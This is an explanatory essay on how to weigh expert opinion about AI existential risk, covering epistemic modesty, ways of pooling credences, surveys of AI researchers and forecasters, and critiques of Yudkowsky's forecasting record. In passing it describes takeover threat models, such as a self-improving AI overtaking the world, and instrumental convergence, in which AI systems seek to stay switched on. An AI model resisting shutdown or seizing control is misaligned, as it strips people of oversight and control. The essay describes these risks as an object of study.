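# Whom to Believe About AI Risk: Epistemic Modesty, Expert Surveys and Yudkowsky's Forecasts

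## What does it mean to be modest about AI risk?

Epistemic modesty is the view that your beliefs should mostly follow those of your peers and of people better placed to judge, rather than your own reading of the arguments. People practise it whenever they take a doctor's word about a drug. It is much harder to practise on existential risk from AI, the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. Serious people's estimates of that chance differ widely, and most people who hear the estimates cannot check the reasoning behind them.

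Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has put the probability of an AI catastrophe below 0.01%, less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and did as much as anyone to start the worry, puts it above 95%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Harford (2026) observed in *The problem with P(doom)* that the jargon for such figures, P(doom), was "suddenly mainstream".

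The mathematician Timothy Gowers illustrates the newcomer's position. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he recalls that climate change had always been his main worry. He knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him, and that he had thought much less about extinction from AI than about climate change. He accepted a colleague's invitation to join the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried he should be.

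A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. An epistemic peer is someone as likely as you to be right about the question at hand. Deference means letting someone's opinion influence your beliefs or decisions because it is theirs, beyond any effect of their arguments. Your personal credence is based on your own reading of the evidence, while your all-things-considered credence also counts other people's opinions as evidence. The two can differ widely. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, has given a personal credence in AI catastrophe of above 50% and an all-things-considered credence of 10 to 20%.

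### Lewis's case for strong modesty

In 2017, Gregory Lewis, a doctor who was then researching catastrophic biological risks, defended one of the strongest forms of modesty anyone holds. He argued that in virtually all cases, you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of any one peer. Weak forms of modesty hardly need defending. For example, if all your neighbours have put their bins out on Tuesday, you have some reason to doubt that collection is on Thursday.

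He starts with two peers, Adam and Beatrice, looking at a tree. They have told each other everything they think relevant, but Adam still gives an 80% chance that it is an oak, while Beatrice gives 40%. Oliver knows nothing about trees but knows that the two are equally good judges. He has no reason to favour either, so he says 60%. If they disagreed about ten thousand trees, Oliver would do better by averaging their estimates than by regularly siding with one of them. Adam also knows that Beatrice is his peer, so he should think it equally likely that either of them is the one misjudging the tree. That the 80% estimate is his own is not evidence about the tree, so he and Beatrice should both move to 60%.

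Lewis argues that averaging with Beatrice doesn't throw away what Adam noticed about the leaves, because that already went into the 80%. If Adam then raises the average because of the leaves, he counts them twice.

The second step is that averaging many people's credences can reduce error. Lewis thinks of brains as bad thermometers for credences, and a bad thermometer gives a better reading if you use it ten times and take the average. If people's errors are independent and scatter around the right value, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. Averaging ten people's credences cuts it to about a third of one person's error, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth. Both conditions matter because averaging reduces scatter but doesn't correct a mistake that everyone shares.

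When some people know far more than you do, meeting them in the middle gives your own view too much weight. Lewis compares a layperson's view to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, because once you have the clock, the sundial adds practically nothing. His working rule is to find the plausible class of experts on a question and believe what they converge on, or to have little confidence in any answer if they don't converge.

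Averaging credences that already include other people's opinions can count some opinions more than once. Suppose Adam announces 80%, and Beatrice, whose personal credence is 40%, averages the two and announces 60%. Charlie looks at the tree, thinks 40%, and averages 80, 60 and 40 to get 60%. The three personal credences were 80, 40 and 40, which average to 53%, so Charlie has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times. Lewis therefore advises people to report their personal credence in public and keep the all-things-considered one mostly for their own decisions. This lets a modest researcher argue publicly that the experts have missed something while acting, for now, on the view that they probably haven't. Without such people, he admits, a modest community would never learn anything new.

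### "Split the difference" is not yet a rule

If two peers give an AI catastrophe probabilities of 1% and 90%, and mean the same thing by it, the arithmetic mean of their estimates is 45.5%. Real forecasters often mean different things. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within a decade, while the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 50%, from 2023, is for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

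One can also average the odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 90% is odds of 9 to 1. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so the pooled odds are

√(1/99 × 9) = √(1/11) ≈ 0.30

and odds of 0.30 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.30/1.30, or about 23%.

Lewis knew that plain averaging had technical faults, but he said that some better rule would give effectively the same answer. That is true in his tree example, where pooling 80% and 40% by odds gives 62% and the plain average is 60%. But for 1% and 90%, the plain average is about twice the pooled figure. The methods can differ substantially when someone's estimate is close to 0 or 1, as estimates of AI risk often are.

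The best theoretical argument for pooling odds is that the result is the same whether peers pool before or after learning something new. Suppose news arrives that is four times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes's rule, both peers multiply their odds by four, which takes their probabilities to about 4% and 97%. The plain average of those is 51%, but averaging before the news gives 45.5%, which the news then raises to 77%. The geometric mean of odds gives 55% in either order. Advocates of the method also point to two large empirical comparisons in which it beat the plain average.

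*Average probabilities, not log odds* takes the other side, using the case of a person who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and cannot tell which to trust. The plain average is 5.5%, while pooling the odds gives 3.2%. In a more extreme example from the same dispute, two surveyors inspect a holiday flat. One gives it a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and the other gives it one in ten trillion. Pooling the odds yields roughly one in three million, but nobody should sleep there. The plain average is appropriate if you think exactly one of the two is right and you don't know which, while pooling the odds suits people who each hold some evidence about the same thing.

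The peers at 1% and 90% seem more like the surveyors than the two thermometers, because people that far apart on AI usually disagree about how the technology works and where it is going. That makes 45.5% seem the better answer, but choosing it requires a judgement about the substance of the dispute, which the newcomer hoped to avoid. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran and colleagues have proposed another rule, multiplying your odds by your peer's, which matches Bayesian updating under some conditions. Under this rule, both peers would move to odds of 1 to 11, or about 8%.

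### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

Yudkowsky attacked modesty in a book chapter that appeared the same autumn as Lewis's essay. He was arguing against a family of views, of which Lewis's is one of the more careful. He accepts Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem, which people often cite in support of these views. It shows that two ideal Bayesian reasoners who start from the same prior probabilities cannot both know, and know that the other knows, that they disagree. But he thinks they agree only because each follows the evidence, including evidence about what the other believes, and that neither ever changes a belief for the sake of agreeing.

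Yudkowsky's main complaint is that modest people discard evidence about themselves. He thinks someone who has studied the research on cognitive bias and trained against it has some reason to expect better judgement than average. A modest person would reply that any crackpot could say the same of his own methods. Yudkowsky tries to write down the principle behind this reply, which he calls Rule M. Under Rule M, you estimate how fallible you are by considering only the broad class you belong to, such as people who think their way of reasoning is good, and you ignore whatever distinguishes you within it. He then applies the rule to dreaming. If a third of the moments in which people think they are awake occur in dreams, Rule M implies that you should be only 67% confident that you are awake now. That is absurd, because waking life is full of evidence that dreams lack, and you may use it even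 if dreamers would misuse the same reasoning.

Yudkowsky's second objection to counting every brain as one signal receiver among many is that it would require believing in God, as most receivers do. When he put this to a defender of the view, the answer was "Just no." He argues that anyone who may say this has taken back the discretion that modesty was supposed to remove. Restricting the vote to eminent scientists doesn't help, since a believer can just as easily restrict it to priests.

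Yudkowsky does defer to people who have earned it. He once spent about two months scripting a lesson on sunk costs, against the advice of his colleague Anna Salamon, who wanted to improvise one and see what happened. By his own account, the script failed miserably. Salamon had heard his reasons and had still been right, so he now hesitates to disagree with her once she has heard him out. He says he would take modesty in general very seriously if he saw modest people outperform everyone else.

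Lewis has a decent answer about God, because he never proposed counting everyone's opinion equally. He puts theism at about 10%. Popular belief moves him little, since most believers did not reach it independently, and philosophers of religion are a self-selected group. The better informed lean towards atheism, but enough excellent thinkers believe that he won't go much lower. Rule M does not apply to him either, since he lets differences in knowledge and skill change the weights. He asks anyone who claims to be an exception for a reason that goes beyond a flaw in the experts. Economists may well have ideological biases, but a critic would also need to be less biased, by enough to make up for everything economists know and the critic doesn't. As for whether contrarians outperform experts, Lewis replies that the successful ones he has watched do better than chance but are still wrong more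 often than not.

An early reader of the essay found the weakest spot in his argument. The reader distinguished the rule that you should give your peers' credences equal weight from the claim that peers exist and that you can identify them. Someone could accept the rule, decide that he had no peers, and ignore everybody. The reader's example was AI. He had heard AI researchers argue against the risk, found their arguments very weak, and concluded that they were not his peers on this subject. He said that if this reasoning is legitimate, it is hard to see how modesty differs from its opposite.

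Lewis thinks it isn't legitimate to trust people less because they disagree with you. A crackpot who believes he has refuted a theorem of set theory makes the same inference when he concludes from the disagreement that mathematicians are fools. Lewis argues that people who respond to disagreement by trusting the other side less generally do worse than people who respond by trusting their own reasons less, so on AI he would move towards the sceptical researchers even if their arguments seemed poor. The reader pressed him on why, if getting one question badly wrong is a reason to trust someone less on the next, it isn't also a reason to trust them less on this one. Lewis conceded some ground for truths so obvious that nearly everyone accepts them, but little beyond that.

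He seems right about the crackpot. But Carl Shulman, another participant in the exchange, pointed out that deciding who counts as a peer takes a great deal of information, and that you often have to go into the arguments themselves to get it. Lewis half concedes this. Once you start correcting for selection, for copied opinions and for which field a question really belongs to, he admits, the procedure comes to look a lot like forming your own view. (He makes one further exception, for modesty itself. Most of the people whose judgement he would respect on the matter reject his strong version, so a consistently modest person would have to give it up. He calls his way out inelegant and accepts the cost.)

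### Why AI risk is a hard case

Somebody can eventually find out who was right about a tree, so Oliver could have checked how Adam and Beatrice did on earlier ones. Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that journalists treat a senior safety researcher's "10%" as an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. People can hold sensible credences about things that have never happened, so the number isn't meaningless. But the lack of a track record removes the most obvious ground for calling two people peers. For AI risk, Oliver would have to score people on related questions and hope that the skill carries over.

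A modest person would also have to decide whose opinions to collect. In *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a doctoral student who researches how likely these risks are tries to do this. AI safety researchers have thought about the problem most, but they chose the field because the problem worried them, and working in it may have biased them further. The wider group of AI researchers avoids some of that selection bias, but many of the critics have plainly not considered the arguments they dismiss. The student estimates a 5 to 95% chance of human-level AI in the next 10 to 40 years and, if it comes, a 0.1 to 95% chance of a permanent catastrophe. These ranges follow Lewis's rule of having little confidence in any answer when experts are divided, and they are honest but almost useless to someone who has to make a decision.

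Selection can also bias an average of opinions. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, considers giving weight to the average view among smart people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on AI risk. He thinks this is better than relying on one person, but warns that the group may overestimate the danger because of who enters it. Averaging would not remove this error, because the group's members share it. People who looked briefly, felt unconvinced and left would presumably err the other way, but there is no list of them to survey.

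Copied opinions can also look like independent agreement. *The problem of graceful deference* (2025) includes a researcher's account of his own deference. He worked on decision theory as an approach to AI safety, and used to defend the choice with technical reasons. He now wishes he had told people in 2016 that he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was, and because it seemed interesting and he knew the mathematics. Listeners could then have responded to it as one man's opinion rather than a field's. He suspects that the belief that very capable AI will arrive within a decade is likewise less of a consensus than it seems. This is Charlie's mistake repeated among hundreds of people, hardly any of whom say which credence they are reporting. He suggests that people who must defer should say that they are doing so, and to whom.

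Much of this deference goes to Yudkowsky, who wrote the case against modesty. Garfinkel says that Yudkowsky does not ask for it, has explained his reasoning at great length so that people can judge it for themselves, and has often expressed worry about people deferring too much. Wei Dai, who has argued with Yudkowsky about AI strategy for many years, replied to the 2025 essay that Yudkowsky is largely responsible for the excessive deference, because he wrote in a highly confident style and did not explicitly push back when people over-deferred to him.

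## What do AI researchers and forecasters say, and how far can their numbers be trusted?

A newcomer who doesn't want to follow Yudkowsky, or any other single person, can ask what larger groups think, starting with AI researchers. Katja Grace of the research organisation AI Impacts has surveyed them repeatedly since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues; journal version October 2025) reports the October 2023 round. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its methods *FAQ* still lists those results as "coming soon", and they do not seem to have appeared. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) describes a rival survey that O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) ran in the summer of 2024.

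Other polls went to people with a particular interest in AI risk or a skill at prediction. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety gave estimates at a summit on existential security. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who gave estimates in rounds and saw the group's answers in between. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which compared specialists with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run geopolitics. The institute now also runs a standing panel, whose 2026 estimates of catastrophe appear in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

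| Source | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023; 2,778 authors from six leading AI venues; 15% response | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024; 4,260 authors of AI papers | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
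| Poll of safety leaders | February 2026; 59 summit guests | Existential risk from AI | Median 25% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 2026; 272 experts | Chance that each of 24 AI risks leads to catastrophe in 2025–2030, e.g. over 1 million deaths or $100 billion lost | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2022; 88 superforecasters and a smaller number of specialists | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts |
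| *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* | 2026; expert panel | Chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | 10% if AI progress is rapid, 2% if it is slow |

Much of the spread in the last column comes from differences in what the surveys asked. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, so an expert could expect several "catastrophes" as the Delphi study defines them and still think extinction very unlikely.

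### Why 5% and 3% are compatible

AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach from the six venues, about 20,000 people. It offered them $50 each and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Each respondent got one of three extinction questions at random. The median answer was 5% for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. It was also 5% for the same question with a limit of 100 years, and 10% for the probability that this outcome results from human inability to control advanced AI.

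That last answer conflicts with the general one, because losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. The gap is smaller than it looks, because people answer in round numbers. On the general question 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, and on the control question 51% did, which was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. Still, the 5% can't be trusted to within a factor of two.

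The UCL team asked respondents to write down their biggest worry about AI, then sorted 3,718 answers into categories. It did not ask for probabilities. Existential risk made up 3.4% of the answers, which O'Donovan and colleagues present as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in media and policy.

The two results are compatible, because 5% is a probability of extinction and 3.4% is the share of people who named existential risk. Every researcher in the UCL sample could have given extinction a 5% chance and still named something else, because disinformation is already here and extinction probably isn't coming. No single worry dominated the list. Malicious use came first, with 10.6%. "Alignment and control" and "advanced AI" were separate categories, with 4.0% and 2.0%. Adding those to existential risk gives up to 9.4% (some answers fell into more than one category), which would rank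 near the top.

The two surveys produced roughly similar results on similar questions. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern, while a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh when ranked by extreme concern. Researchers in both samples were also optimistic overall. In the UCL survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

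The UCL result is good evidence that few researchers put extinction first among their concerns. O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", but their question can't establish that, because someone can worry most about misuse and still think there is a one-in-twenty chance of a far worse disaster.

The two teams also disagree about the response rate for UCL's survey, which UCL puts at 7.6% and AI Impacts at 4%. UCL emailed 99,516 authors, of whom 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 finished it and 4,260 were included in the analysis. UCL's figure counts everyone who started, while AI Impacts' counts only those included in the analysis. Both are well below the 15% for AI Impacts' own survey, and UCL offered no payment, so its sample may lean more towards people who already had views to share.

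### Are AI researchers experts on this?

People who know how to build AI don't necessarily know where it will lead, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. The best evidence for this doubt comes from their own survey. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

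In all three published rounds, the forecast date for occupations was more than sixty years later than the date for tasks, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about particular jobs, and respondents had to name one job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking first of a job that is hard to automate may have led them to give a later date. A smaller difference in wording also affected the answers. People who were asked for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away, while the probabilities that others gave for fixed years implied 34 years.

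Researchers' forecasts also change. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, conducted before and after ChatGPT's launch, the forecast date for AI being able to do all tasks moved thirteen years earlier. It had shifted by only one year over the previous six. In 2023, respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. AI has since solved famous open problems, so that order already looks wrong.

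Averaging thousands of guesses can't remove an error that a question's wording introduces into everyone's answers. Grace and colleagues defend their survey by appealing to this averaging, but the 70-year gap between the average answers to differently worded questions is an error of that kind.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking AI researchers for forecasts, because doing so treats them as if they had privileged access to the future. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, they write that the value of researchers' views "lay not in their predictive power" but in what they reveal about how people close to the technology see its risks. Other critics doubt that respondents analysed the danger at all before putting a number on it. Only 10.3% said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of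 smarter-than-human machines.

Grace uses that low figure to answer the usual suspicion about her survey, that worried people were keener to respond. She replies that the sample contained few such people. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. She also looked separately at respondents who had thought about the social impacts "a little" or "very little", which at most meant that the subject had come up in conversation a few times. Their median for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as everyone else's.

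This answers most of the worry about bias, because people who have barely thought about a topic don't spend fifteen minutes on a survey to campaign about it. Some bias could still come from people who decline because they dislike the subject. Of twelve people who told AI Impacts why they had declined the 2024 survey, two said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Grace also found two demographic groups that were less likely to respond and held somewhat different views. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they make up only about a tenth of the researchers. People who took their first degree in Asia gave higher estimates of risk, so more responses from them would probably have raised the overall figures.

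The unchanged median makes it harder to defer to AI researchers as experts on extinction. If people who have hardly considered the question give the same answer as people who have, 5% may simply be what a technically educated person says when asked without warning. Respondents who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. Reflection may confirm the first impression, or people who already find the danger plausible may be more likely to keep thinking about it.

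Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts has the same problem. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. This idea is one of the basic arguments that AI is dangerous. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. That gives you some reason to discount their confidence, since it is hard to reject an argument you haven't heard, but it doesn't show that learning the argument would change their minds.

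People may also write "5%" when they mean something tiny. Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran the 2022 tournament, found that college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI to be almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. Grace thinks her respondents are unlikely to have made this mistake. She's probably right about the median, since a researcher who means one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number will type 0 or 1 rather than 5.

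She makes a modest claim for the survey. People used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and thousands of answers show that this is false. Rough guesses are enough to show that, but not to choose between 1% and 10%.

Safety leaders have at least thought about the problem, and their median of 25% is five times higher. But they came to the summit because they work on AI risk. One critic of the poll complained that the guests had been picked from a single circle of like-minded people, which left out people around Yudkowsky's institute and the protest group Pause AI, among others. Those people would presumably have given higher numbers, so inviting more people from the safety world might have raised the median, whereas inviting sceptics as well would have lowered it.

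More recent evidence covers what researchers want done. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, while 39% said faster progress would. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may well have shifted, but the surveys asked different questions, so we can't tell by how much. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They warn of "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatures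 show that many insiders take this possibility seriously, but only people who agreed signed, and their signatures don't show how likely they think it is.

### What the forecasting tournament found

If AI researchers lack practice at forecasting, perhaps we should defer to practised forecasters instead. The 2022 tournament tested what happens when superforecasters and specialists compare their views. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams with others from their own group, and later in mixed teams, where the two groups had to explain their reasoning to each other. The organisers rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as good forecasts.

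By the end of the tournament, the superforecasters' median for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%. The AI experts' median was 3%, about eight times as high, and a small group of experts on existential risk in general gave 4.75%. The AI experts' median is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.49% to 10%, while the superforecasters' interval runs from 0.10% to 0.75%. The tournament asked only about extinction, while AI Impacts also includes "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which would explain some of the difference between the AI experts' 3% and AI Impacts' 5%.

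Months of argument barely changed the superforecasters' or the specialists' estimates. The superforecasters should have raised theirs if they had simply not known the case for worry, and the specialists should have lowered theirs if they had simply neglected how rarely such disasters happen. A believer in epistemic modesty would have expected both changes. It seems that the two groups either didn't accept each other as peers on this question or started from beliefs about AI that argument couldn't change.

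In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 tournament questions whose answers were known by then. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, but superforecasters were further off on AI progress. One question was whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%. Yudkowsky also had a forecast on record for it.

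The specialists gave the actual outcome a probability of 8.6%, about 3.7 times the other group's 2.3%. By Bayes's rule, someone who had begun with even odds on which group understood AI progress better would now be about 79% confident that the specialists did. But one question can't settle much, and the specialists' forecast was also poor.

More importantly, participants' accuracy on the short-run questions had no correlation with their beliefs about long-run risk. The case for deferring to superforecasters assumes that skill at short-run questions carries over to long-run ones. If it does, and if the low estimates are right, you would expect the better forecasters in the tournament to lean low, but they leaned neither way. Three years is a short time and only some of the 38 questions were about AI, so a weak connection could easily have gone undetected. But the main reason for preferring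 0.38% to 3% was the superforecasters' record, and so far that record doesn't favor either estimate.

### How fast will it come?

Missing the Olympiad medal by so much matters more if the danger depends on speed, and the institute's 2026 panel thinks that it does. Its experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. Suppose someone takes those two figures on trust, ignores the possibilities in between, and thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. The overall risk comes to

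0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

If the same person then decides that rapid progress has a 60% chance, their estimate of the risk rises to 6.8%, even though they haven't changed their mind about how dangerous AI is at a given speed. A forecaster who gave a low risk partly because AI seemed likely to advance slowly should raise that estimate when AI advances quickly.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress is riskier because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. In the rapid case, the experts attributed roughly two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as many as a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

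The panel doesn't expect the most capable systems soon. In April and May 2026, the institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. It also advocates a policy: according to Axios' *First look* (2026), it wants the world to delay superintelligence until 2040. In its latest forecast, from November 2026, every author wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before that update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029.

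The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will excel at one occupation, while the panel forecasts when AI will beat strong professionals in every occupation that is mainly mental work. Someone could accept 2027 for the first milestone and 2050 for the second if they think AI research is unusually easy to automate, or that law, medicine and management will take much longer.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project don't believe that, however. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a harder test than the panel's, and the date is some twenty years earlier. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading laboratory. The panel answered about six months before they published that estimate, so its members may since have moved closer to their view, but a few months of news is unlikely to explain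 a gap of two decades.

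## What does Yudkowsky's forecasting record show?

Yudkowsky has warned about AI for some twenty years but has rarely attached probabilities to dates, so nobody can score him on dozens of questions as the organisers of the 2022 tournament could score its participants. Anyone who wants to judge his record has to piece it together from old essays, a long debate and a few bets. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, made the best-known attempt in June 2022.

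Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had published an essay known as "Death with Dignity". He hinted that it was an April Fools' joke, then made fairly clear that he meant it. He wrote that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone and that the most anyone could hope for was to die with dignity. The essay frightened many readers, although it contained hardly any new arguments. Garfinkel took this as a sign that they were reacting simply to the fact that Yudkowsky held this view.

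In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel argues that people should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time thinking about AI risk. Garfinkel still thinks AI with the wrong goals may deserve more attention than any other existential risk. He put the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe this century in the low to mid single-digit percentages, but warned that his view changed a lot.

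But he expected exaggerated alarm to do harm. Funders might neglect other dangers, newcomers might become anxious or feel alienated, and a community that looks like a cult has trouble recruiting. He later added a more remote worry, that someone convinced of imminent doom would do something drastic.

The post gives six examples of what Garfinkel considers dramatic overconfidence. He called them cherry-picked and said that a full survey would surely look better. He later explained that he had read old white papers and mailing lists some years before, and had come away thinking that some bold and mistaken belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage. When he wrote the post, he used the cases that came to mind first. Such a list can show that Yudkowsky has made serious errors, but not how often he makes them.

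### Two clear misses

In an essay he last revised in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology capable of destroying the planet would arrive "no later than 2010", but it still does not exist. He thought somebody would almost certainly misuse such technology, and that humanity would wipe itself out unless superintelligence came first. As Garfinkel understands it, this fear was a large part of the reason for founding what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which at first aimed to quickly build a superhuman AI itself.

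The second miss concerns that AI project. In 2001 the institute's best guess was that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". It was also developing a programming language called Flare, which, according to its documentation, would solve problems that no other language could realistically handle. As late as 2005, Yudkowsky thought that with his latest theory a few brilliant people might be enough to build the AI. Garfinkel knows of no promising later work that builds on any of this.

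Yudkowsky was about twenty in 1999. One critic of the post compared the nanotechnology example to digging up somebody's high-school essay, and pointed out that Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Garfinkel stands by the example. Few people that age decide for themselves that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade, then found an organisation and spend years trying to prevent it. The old forecast also resembles the current one in predicting near-term doom from an emerging technology with a confidence that few others share. That seems enough to make it relevant, but it is only one forecast, made more than 25 years ago.

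The AI forecast deserves less criticism. In 1999, Yudkowsky named 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself into superintelligence. In the original text, he called this "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, he will have been about seven years early on a forecast made nearly thirty years ahead. He did much worse at predicting how it would happen. He expected a small team to design a mind from a theory of intelligence, but today's companies train huge networks on large amounts of data.

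### A brain in a box in a basement

Garfinkel's third example is the 2008 debate about AI takeoff between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for his scenario. In it, a small team in a basement uses some deep new insights to write an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, and the AI improves so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson thought that computing power and accumulated content, which we might now call data, would matter more than Yudkowsky allowed.

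Hanson once raised the idea of the economy growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, a factor of a hundred billion billion. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't sound right, except perhaps at the tail end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He imagined some years of work to reach a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude on the way to nanotechnology, and more after that. Garfinkel is right that this is an extraordinary forecast even with the qualifications.

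Garfinkel finds Yudkowsky's reasons for it weak. Yudkowsky argued that the human genome fits into less than a gigabyte, that the brain doesn't look very complicated next to an operating system, and that a small change in architecture separates us from chimpanzees, who do no science. He also argued that natural selection, a simple process, produced the human mind. Garfinkel accepts that the genome may limit how much code a human-like AI needs, perhaps to ten million lines. But a short program can take an enormous amount of computing to train, so we can't infer much from the length of the code about whether someone could build such an AI in a basement.

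Hanson also made some bad predictions. He expected AI to be able to use CYC, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Language models have since learned from vast amounts of ordinary writing, and CYC looks like a dead end. He also arrived at a timeline of about 300 years, partly by asking experts how far their fields had come towards human-level performance. One expert reported 5% progress in twenty years on reasoning by analogy. By 2022, a language model could mostly solve the letter puzzles used in that work.

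Paul Christiano, who disagrees with Yudkowsky about takeoff, thought in 2022 that Yudkowsky's overall view in the debate had held up better than Hanson's. He thought Yudkowsky had been more accurate about how soon AI would matter and whether general methods would beat specialised engineering, but that events had favoured Hanson on the central question of whether a small group could suddenly take over the world. A defender of Yudkowsky answered that OpenAI had only about thirty people when it released GPT-2 and about sixty for GPT-3. Ten months later, GPT-4 came out with almost 300 listed contributors, and the defender conceded that this counted against him.

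The evidence since then is more mixed than either side might have expected. The AI build-out is far larger than a basement project. By late October 2026, five American technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, much of it for data centres, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026).

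On the other side, Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in what models can do to better algorithms. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outsiders have usually guessed too high. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's belief that insight matters more than hardware, but not much to the idea that AI could be built in a basement. A home computer that performs a hundred trillion operations a second would need about thirty thousand years to perform 10²⁶. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, presumably because people find better algorithms by running experiments.

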